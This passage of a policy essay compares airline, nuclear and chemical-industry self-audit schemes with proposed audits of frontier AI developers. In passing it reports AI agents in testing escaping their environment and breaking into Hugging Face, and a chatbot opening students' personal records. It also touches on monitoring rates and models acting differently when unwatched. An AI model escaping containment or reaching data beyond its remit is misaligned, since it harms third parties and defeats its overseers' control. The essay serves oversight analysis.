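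The findings were useful, and they showed problems in both companies' models. But an airline that audits a partner looks at manuals, training records and maintenance, while OpenAI and Anthropic looked only at what the models did when prompted. They did not examine how the other company protects its model files or decides that a model is ready for release. Neither company had to correct what the other found, as an airline's code-share partner must.

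The motive was also different, because Delta sells tickets on its partners' flights and suffers if one crashes, while OpenAI does not sell Claude. Competition can also get in the way. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A voluntary audit is weak when the company being audited can withdraw access at any time, and a rival doing the audit may not report everything it finds if it hopes to be treated kindly in return.

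### Evaluators and government institutes

Private evaluators and government institutes test new models more regularly, but they mostly work with whatever access the developer gives them.

METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It had about four weeks and could see the model's written reasoning, which developers often keep from outsiders. METR does not take payment from developers for such evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Other evaluators are commercial firms that developers pay, often on private terms.

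The government institutes don't depend on developers for money. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, dates from 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and late that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company and published their results. Those agreements were voluntary, and neither institute could stop a release because of what it found. Li reported that some members of the SAFA working group also doubt that CAISI has the resources for the testing that frontier models now need.

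In September 2026 the heads of several developers publicly supported "embedding" outside evaluators, or placing them inside the company. More than 100 researchers and others in the field replied with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked each company to bring in several organisations and let them keep full editorial control over their reports, disclose where they disagree, and explain what access they had and on what terms. Under these conditions, OpenAI could not have required that it approve METR's report.

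Under the letter's criteria, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. A fixed fee from the developer would apparently be acceptable. IATA would not meet these criteria, because the airlines it audits are also the members that govern it. A body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet them either if it sent its own evaluators, though it could write standards for independent evaluators to use.

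### What the law requires

Three American states and the European Union have rules on frontier developers, and they differ most on outside checks.

| Rule | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No audit; developers report how far they used outside evaluators | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audit by an independent third party | Most duties January 2027; audits January 2028 |
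| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | AI Act duties August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and make sure they follow the framework in practice. The law also requires audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements, as MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The law leaves much of each framework's content to the developer, so two companies could pass audits against quite different plans, whereas IATA's auditors use one manual for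 every airline.

An industry-run audit might satisfy the Illinois law if the industry body did not conduct the audits. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill's independence criteria include limits on financial ties. These limits must allow an ordinary audit fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. But a body funded by developers' membership fees and governed by a board of their representatives would have difficulty qualifying as an independent third party. A separate firm that was certified by the industry body and used the industry's checklist would have a better chance.

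The Illinois law would also conflict with confidentiality rules like IATA's. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, so developers would have to accept more openness than airlines do.

Supporters of audits also pushed for them in California and New York, but neither final law included the audit clauses, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Both states require developers to publish safety plans, but neither has a clear way to check that companies follow them, as the law firm Akerman pointed out before Illinois's governor signed SB 315.

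California and New York therefore have no audit duty that an industry scheme could satisfy, but a scheme could still gain legal force there. Under California's law, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promised an annual industry audit, skipping the audit could be a violation. The same is probably true in New York. However, a developer might choose not to include such a promise.

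The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models are to test those models themselves and also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it gives developers an incentive not to find anyone.

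An industry-run audit modelled on IOSA would not fit the code very well, because the code calls for tests of a particular model and IOSA examines an organisation. Under the code, outside evaluators should also have no financial or managerial dependence on the developer that could influence them. As in Illinois, an industry body could certify evaluators more easily than it could employ them.

Federal law is further behind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would require developers to submit their technology to outside reviews, an idea OpenAI supports (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves.

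In December, the newsletter Transformer described two competing proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Congress has passed neither of these, nor the FRONTIER Act. An industry body's auditors could perhaps carry out the reviews under the FRONTIER Act, if the government accepted them. Under the MONITOR Act, an industry audit could at most support an application for approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, it could not replace the government's evaluators.

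### Private verifiers with a government licence

Some proposals would have private organisations check AI developers under a government licence. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version they called "regulatory markets". The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk. Private regulators would devise ways of achieving it and apply for licences. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the results and could take a licence away.

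Clark and Hadfield's idea is that competing private regulators could hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency. The weak point is that developers would choose their own regulator, just as Gujarat's factories chose the auditors who reported so little pollution. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to withdraw licences from lenient regulators, but it must be able to identify them. Accident figures reveal problems slowly even for airlines, and a catastrophe caused by AI might come without any earlier warning in the statistics.

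SB 813, a California bill, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would have given developers a commercial reason to seek certification, much as code-shares do for airlines. Critics objected that the bill could protect a careless developer with a lenient certifier. It did not become law that year. Hashim and colleagues reported that in November 2026 California unveiled a new set of proposals that includes independent monitors for AI labs.

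### Audits with graded levels of confidence

The most detailed published design is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, and that they see information the company does not publish.

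The design has four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how safe the company is. Level 1 roughly matches the best current practice, in which outsiders get limited access for a limited time. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

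An IOSA registration has no equivalent grade to show how thoroughly the auditors looked, and IATA's maturity scores rate the airline rather than the audit. Under the levels, a developer could not present four weeks of outside testing as a full inspection. The developer would still usually pay the auditor, though, and the paper discusses the risks of that arrangement and some alternatives. The levels are a proposal, and companies are free to ignore them.

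Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC, which certifies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and other controls, with quarterly technical tests of the agents. It is mainly meant to reassure business customers and does not cover whether a developer can keep its most capable unreleased models under control.

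The schedule is quarterly because the technology changes quickly. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for continuous assurance, with auditors reassessing when the risks change. In the two years between IOSA audits, a frontier developer may replace its best model several times.

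## Could AI developers run an audit like this one?

AI developers could copy six features of IOSA: the written standards, the site visit, the rule that an airline must fix its faults before IATA lists it, the two-year registration, the loss of membership for airlines that drop out, and acceptance by regulators. The table shows these features copied without changes for a hypothetical frontier developer whose first audit ends on 1 March 2027.

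| IOSA feature | Direct copy for the developer |
|---|---|
| Written standards | One manual for all developers, covering security, testing, release decisions and incidents |
| Site visit | Six auditors spend five days at its offices |
| Findings closed before listing | It has until 1 March 2028 to fix every fault |
| Two-year registry | Its listing expires on 1 March 2029 |
| Loss of membership | It leaves the industry body if the listing lapses |
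| Regulators' acceptance | A government takes the report in place of a check it already requires |

### What carries over

The manual would be easiest to write for the parts that cover the company rather than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks that auditors might cover into risks from the model (such as dangerous capabilities), the system around it (such as access controls and incident response) and governance (such as board oversight and release decisions). IATA checks that a rule is in an airline's manuals and that staff follow it. Both checks would work for a rule that only named employees may copy a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), or that a safety officer can halt a release.

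The manual would be much weaker on the models. A standard on pilot training works because airlines broadly agree on what a trained pilot can do. Developers have no agreed test for whether a model would hide a dangerous ability, so the manual could require them to look for one but could not define a passing result. Competitors writing a manual together may also require only what they all do already. IATA avoids requirements that many of its airlines could not meet. If three founding companies decided by consensus, any one of them could block a standard it expected to fail.

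An airline does the same things every day, so auditors who watch a few flights and simulator sessions during a five-day visit see roughly what happens the rest of the year. An AI developer decides whether to release a major model perhaps a few times a year, and probably not during the week of the audit, so the auditors would have to reconstruct old decisions from records. They could also run drills, for example by asking staff to shut down a misbehaving system and timing them. The audit's price, which angered Widerøe, would be trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

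Finding auditors would be harder. IATA can use serving airline pilots because a pilot auditing another airline learns little that would help a competitor. A researcher auditing a rival AI developer might see very valuable training methods. Former employees are the obvious alternative, but many presumably still own shares in the company they left.

IATA's rule that an airline must close every finding before it is listed would also work for ordinary faults at AI developers. A developer that keeps no log of who copied its model weights can start one, and an auditor can check it a month later. But some findings would have no known fix. A developer that could not show its model behaves the same way when nobody is watching might not know how to close that finding in 12 months, or at all. The registry might stay empty unless the scheme accepted plans in place of fixes, as IATA's Active Implementation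 does for some items, but it would then list companies that had not solved their hardest problems.

The two-year registration is the part of IOSA that suits AI developers least. If the hypothetical developer released a major model every six months, it would release four during one registration period, and its auditors would have tested none of them. Even a quick audit can be out of date by the time it is published. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 before they published the results.

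IATA requires an airline to report a new aircraft type within 30 days, and a developers' scheme could require the same for each new model. But when an airline buys a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has already certified the design. No authority certifies AI models, so the scheme's auditors would also have to do much of the certification work. It would make more sense to audit the company every year or two and check each major model separately than to use a single cycle for both.

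The check would also have to begin before release, because a model can do harm while its developer is testing it, whereas an airline does not carry passengers on an aircraft that is still in development. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. According to August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. August, who audits AI systems, wants independent audits to cover test environments as well as released products.

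AI developers could easily adopt a rule for expelling members, but it would be harder to enforce than IATA's. IATA could lose 21 small airlines without serious harm. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) expelled one of its three founders, it would lose a third of its members, perhaps a third of its income, and its influence over a company that might have the most capable model in the world.

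An industry-run audit scheme would have few existing regulatory checks to replace, since AI developers face few requirements like the American code-share audits. Under the Illinois law, the scheme could probably do no more than offer a checklist or certify outside firms.

### Who argues for a developer-run scheme

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for AI modelled on IOSA. Demis Hassabis's July 2026 essay used FINRA as its model, and others prefer the nuclear industry's example. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the aviation safety system as a whole, listing approval of new designs, compulsory accident reports, government research and criminal charges among the reasons flying is so safe. Most of these depend on governments, so the example is a better argument for a regulator than for a trade association's audit.

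The strongest argument for a developer-run scheme is that the companies know the most about their models. An aviation authority can hire retired captains and mechanics, but few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model. There are so few independent experts that the same names recur. Li reports that the group planning SAFA has discussed Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes founded the evaluator METR, and Christiano advises the US government's testing centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

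Hassabis's main argument is speed. In the July essay, Hassabis wrote that testing must be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). IATA's yearly revisions are already faster than most governments', and a developers' body could change a standard within weeks of an incident. But it could relax a standard just as fast, whereas legislators have to relax a statute in public.

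A private scheme can also cross borders more easily than a law can. IATA's auditors use one manual everywhere, and developers sell the same models in many countries. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the next day Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, according to Stan. A private scheme would not have to wait for a treaty. IATA's registry includes Chinese airlines, and its auditors can visit them, but SAFA's three founders are American companies. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to let their auditors inspect its offices, and the American government would be unlikely to let Chinese auditors inspect the founders' offices.

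The companies also have a shared interest in avoiding a disaster. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another and thinks they could learn from the nuclear industry, but also considers government regulation essential. Nash studied environmental codes in American trade associations and found that associations imposed them in industries that the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Such an industry has a reason to start a scheme, but it may be satisfied with one that mainly improves its image.

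### Who argues against

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues against relying on the companies in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). He thinks AI developers should make decisions in the public interest. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI. According to Li, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new institutions without solving the problem.

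Some objections concern how few companies there are. Three rivals who agree on what a model must pass before release might draw scrutiny from competition authorities, especially if the tests were expensive for newcomers. A large developer can also refuse to take part and keep releasing models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Most large airlines had joined IOSA before IATA made it compulsory, so the holdouts were mainly small carriers, whereas Meta is a large company with its own data centres and enormous numbers of users.

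The other objections are that the audit would lack settled standards and regulatory backing. IATA based its first manual largely on ICAO standards that governments had been refining for almost 60 years, while AI evaluation methods are changing from one model to the next. An airline that fails IOSA still has to satisfy its national regulator, but a developer that failed SAFA's audit would in most places have no licence to lose.

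*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a position between the two camps. It calls for private auditors with public oversight and says they must be independent of the companies. That would allow an industry body to help write the standards while someone else did the audits. Supporters and critics disagree mostly over four questions, and there is at least some evidence on each.

### Is there a state floor?

IOSA complements state oversight that already existed, at least on paper. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) similarly complements an existing government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). American utilities founded INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors visit every nuclear power plant in the United States. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment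 for the nuclear safety policeman*).

INPO has therefore succeeded alongside state regulation, not in place of it. A utility can't run a reactor without the NRC's licence, and it must comply with the NRC's rules whatever INPO thinks. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

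INPO also offers better evidence than IOSA that a private scheme can weaken the public one. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. The NRC, under direction from the White House, now plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and Nieh has defended the cut by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Several of the newest reactor companies have been reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026, of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, only one was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. If the government cuts its inspections because of INPO, companies that stay out of INPO could end up with less oversight from both.

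One of the reactor companies, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. This suggests that private standards are easier to adopt when the public rules are clear, and AI developers would be adopting them before that point.

The US federal government has mostly encouraged developers so far, as with the White House accord, while Illinois, California, New York and the European Union have started to set minimum requirements. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its frontier AI law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

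A scheme might not need a full licensing system if its members believed one was coming. Andrew King, a business professor who has long studied industry self-regulation, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use outside pressure, including the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members. The three companies planning SAFA probably feel that threat now, but it could fade if Congress lost interest.

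A private audit scheme would clearly have a floor of state oversight beneath it if a government gained the power to block or withdraw a model, and used it at least once against a developer that had failed to fix a serious fault. A weaker sign would be Illinois officials reading the audits after 2028 and penalising a developer for what they contain. The law will not provide much of a floor if officials ignore the reports, as happened when the FAA's inspector never obtained Colgan Air's.

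### Does exclusion cost anything?

In 1989 the main US chemical trade association responded to the industry's poor reputation with a programme called Responsible Care. Five years earlier, a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the association's codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with local communities, but there were no explicit sanctions for members that did not carry them out, so a company lost little by ignoring them.

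*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other American chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than the rest, and the study estimated that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure, but the result does not support the idea that peer pressure alone is enough.

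*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how such a scheme can go wrong. Poor performers may join to share in the others' good name, whereas in IOSA the safer airlines seem more likely to join. Members may also make less effort once they have the badge, and companies outside may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified such problems in Responsible Care six years before King and Lenox published their results.

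In 2002 an industry representative said that the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and now required members to follow a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a federal report cited in the Tuck School article, King and Lenox's research played a direct role in the reform. An AI scheme could include outside verification from the start instead of adding it a decade later.

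INPO is voluntary too, but staying out is expensive for anyone with a working reactor, because insurers use its practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a plant and how much to charge. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney traces this to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law under which the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to care how other utilities run their plants. The start-ups that have hesitated over INPO mostly have no operating reactor to insure, so they lose little by waiting.

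The pressure on airlines to undergo the audit came largely from code-share partners. A few kinds of company could put similar pressure on AI developers, though none is an exact equivalent.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which developers run their models, and they sell access to many models under their own contracts, so a provider could refuse to host a developer that had not passed an audit. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and Google competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict enforcement would sometimes hurt a provider's own investment, or could lead to accusations that the provider was using safety to punish a competitor. The rule would also have no effect on developers with enough data centres of their own.

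Business customers are the closest match to airlines in one respect, because a bank that puts a developer's model in its own app is selling someone else's service under its own name, much as Delta did with Swissair. Customers will blame the bank if the model gives them terrible advice. So banks and hospitals have reason to ask for an audit, and governments could make one a condition of their contracts. But a bank mostly cares about its own data and customers, and has little commercial reason to ask whether the developer's unreleased models could help someone attack a power grid. Airlines' interests were better aligned, because a crash that killed the partner's passengers was also the disaster the audit was meant to prevent.

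Insurers would care about the cost of harm to strangers if the developer were legally liable for it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. This proposal is the closest in AI to the arrangement that made INPO matter. Dattani co-founded AIUC, which certifies AI agents, and so has a business interest in the idea.

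Suppose five AI developers agree to split the cost of any accident equally. If one of them causes $1 billion of damage, each pays $200 million, so each has a strong reason to inspect the others beforehand. But the developer that caused the accident also pays only $200 million instead of the full $1 billion, so pooling makes each developer less careful about its own work unless the insurer inspects thoroughly and charges careless members more. A nuclear operator also loses its own reactor in a major accident, which keeps it careful even when costs are pooled. It isn't clear that an AI developer would lose anything comparable, because it could repair or replace the model and go on selling.

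Investors might add some pressure. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, whose standards guide companies on what to tell investors, lists IOSA in its standard for airlines, according to IATA. A similar line would be easy to add to a standard for AI companies, though investors excited about a developer's growth may give it little attention.

Exclusion would clearly matter if a major cloud provider, insurer or government buyer turned away a large developer for lack of an audit. Earlier signs would be noticeably lower insurance premiums for audited developers, or large customers starting to require the audit in their contracts. Either would mean that insurers or customers had begun to play the role that code-share partners play for IOSA. If every developer can sell to everyone without an audit, the scheme is closer to the early Responsible Care.

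### Can anyone check the results?

Even for airlines, it is hard to tell how much IOSA reduces accidents, although IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. The AI industry has no equivalent of either number. It has no agreed definition of an accident that separates a wrong answer from a break-in at another company, and no standard measure of exposure comparable to flights. Developers could count conversations or tasks, but drafting a birthday message and spending a day inside a company's network would each count as one task.

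Developers and their customers also leave many failures unrecorded. August starts each audit by asking the organisation for records of anomalies and near misses, and most have none. At one university, a chatbot meant for general questions had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but wrote no report because nobody had told them to. The EU's duty to report serious incidents will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027, and it would not cover near misses. The largest companies may have the opposite problem. By late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that figure means little without a definition of an incident and the number of tasks the models carried out.

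Simply counting the incidents would reward developers that don't look for them. Suppose two companies each run 10 million agent tasks. The first has good monitoring, which catches 80 per cent of its agents' misbehaviour, and it logs 200 incidents. The second catches 5 per cent and logs 20. The true totals are

first developer: 200 ÷ 0.80 = 250 incidents, or 25 per million tasks

second developer: 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 incidents, or 40 per million tasks

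The second developer is worse, but its published record looks ten times better. Airlines have this problem with minor events, but they have it much less with crashes, which are hard to hide.

Auditors could estimate the total number of incidents, including those the developer missed, by planting harmless examples of misbehaviour in its systems without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff caught 30 of 100 planted examples, the auditors would divide the number of logged incidents by 0.3. The estimate would probably still be too low, because real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the examples auditors can think of, but it would at least let them compare one developer's record with another's.

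This would not measure the risk that most worries the people who want audits, a catastrophe that has never happened. If the chance of one is 1 per cent a year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, the probability is 0.90¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe is less than three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher, so anyone who already suspected that the danger was high could reasonably go on suspecting it. The developers could present the same decade as proof that their audit works.

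Nuclear power has had the same difficulty, so INPO's supporters use more frequent events as evidence. In 1998, 19 years after INPO's founding, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so plant owners have a reason to track them. The lack of another Three Mile Island is weaker evidence, since the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. INPO's inspections did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

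AI developers could track events comparable to reactor shutdowns, such as agents leaving their test environments, staff gaining unauthorized access to model weights, or monitoring systems failing. These happen often enough to count. Whether they predict a catastrophe is unknown, and a company might learn to avoid the events that auditors count without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Another obstacle, which better records would not remove, is the small number of developers. IOSA has 449 airlines on its registry and many more outside it, while there are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers. If all the American ones joined in the same year, there would be no comparison group. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members because there were many of both, and because federal law made large plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the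 programme. The evidence against the programme therefore did not have to come from the chemical association that ran it.

To find out whether an AI audit works, governments would therefore need to require every large developer, audited or not, to report the same kinds of incident and how much work its models had done. Several years of these reports, starting before the first audits, would show whether each company's incident rate fell after the audits began. With so few companies, the result would still be uncertain. Without reports from before the audits, it would be almost useless, and developers are due to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026.

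### Who picks and pays the auditor?

The White House accord leaves each developer to choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment that made their auditors more honest. SAFA would also certify auditors, so developers would presumably choose from an approved list. This is close to how IOSA worked until IATA took over the auditing. Non-conformities jumped after that change, which suggests the earlier version is a poor one to copy, though IATA's new method may explain part of the jump.

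IATA's present arrangement works better with 449 airlines than it would with three developers. IATA loses little if a harsh report annoys one airline, and an auditor who has upset one airline can work for another. An auditor approved by SAFA might have three possible clients, all of them on SAFA's board. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would not help much if the same three companies paid for everything.

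INPO's inspectors are more independent, though its members fund it. It has 300 staff of its own and borrows about 60 more people from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). A large permanent staff can build expertise and doesn't have to find the next client. INPO can also borrow engineers more safely than an AI body could, because many utilities sell electricity in different regions and have fewer secrets from one another.

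Some campaigners expect AI auditors to work like accounting firms, a comparison made in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Accounting supports the idea only if AI auditors are inspected too. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but Congress created a board to inspect those firms in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Companies must pay a fee towards the board's costs, so an auditor's client can't cut off the board's funding. A fund for AI, financed by similar fees, could pay for surprise repeat audits, even if developers still hired their own auditors for the main one.

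As with IATA, sending in a second team soon after the first would show how much the auditors miss. For AI, a government institute or another body the developers do not control would have to pick that team. If both teams found mostly the same faults, the developers could reasonably keep choosing their own auditors. If the second team regularly found serious faults that the first had missed, as the engineers did in Gujarat, someone else should choose them. This test would work only if developers gave the second team the same access, which they can currently refuse to do.
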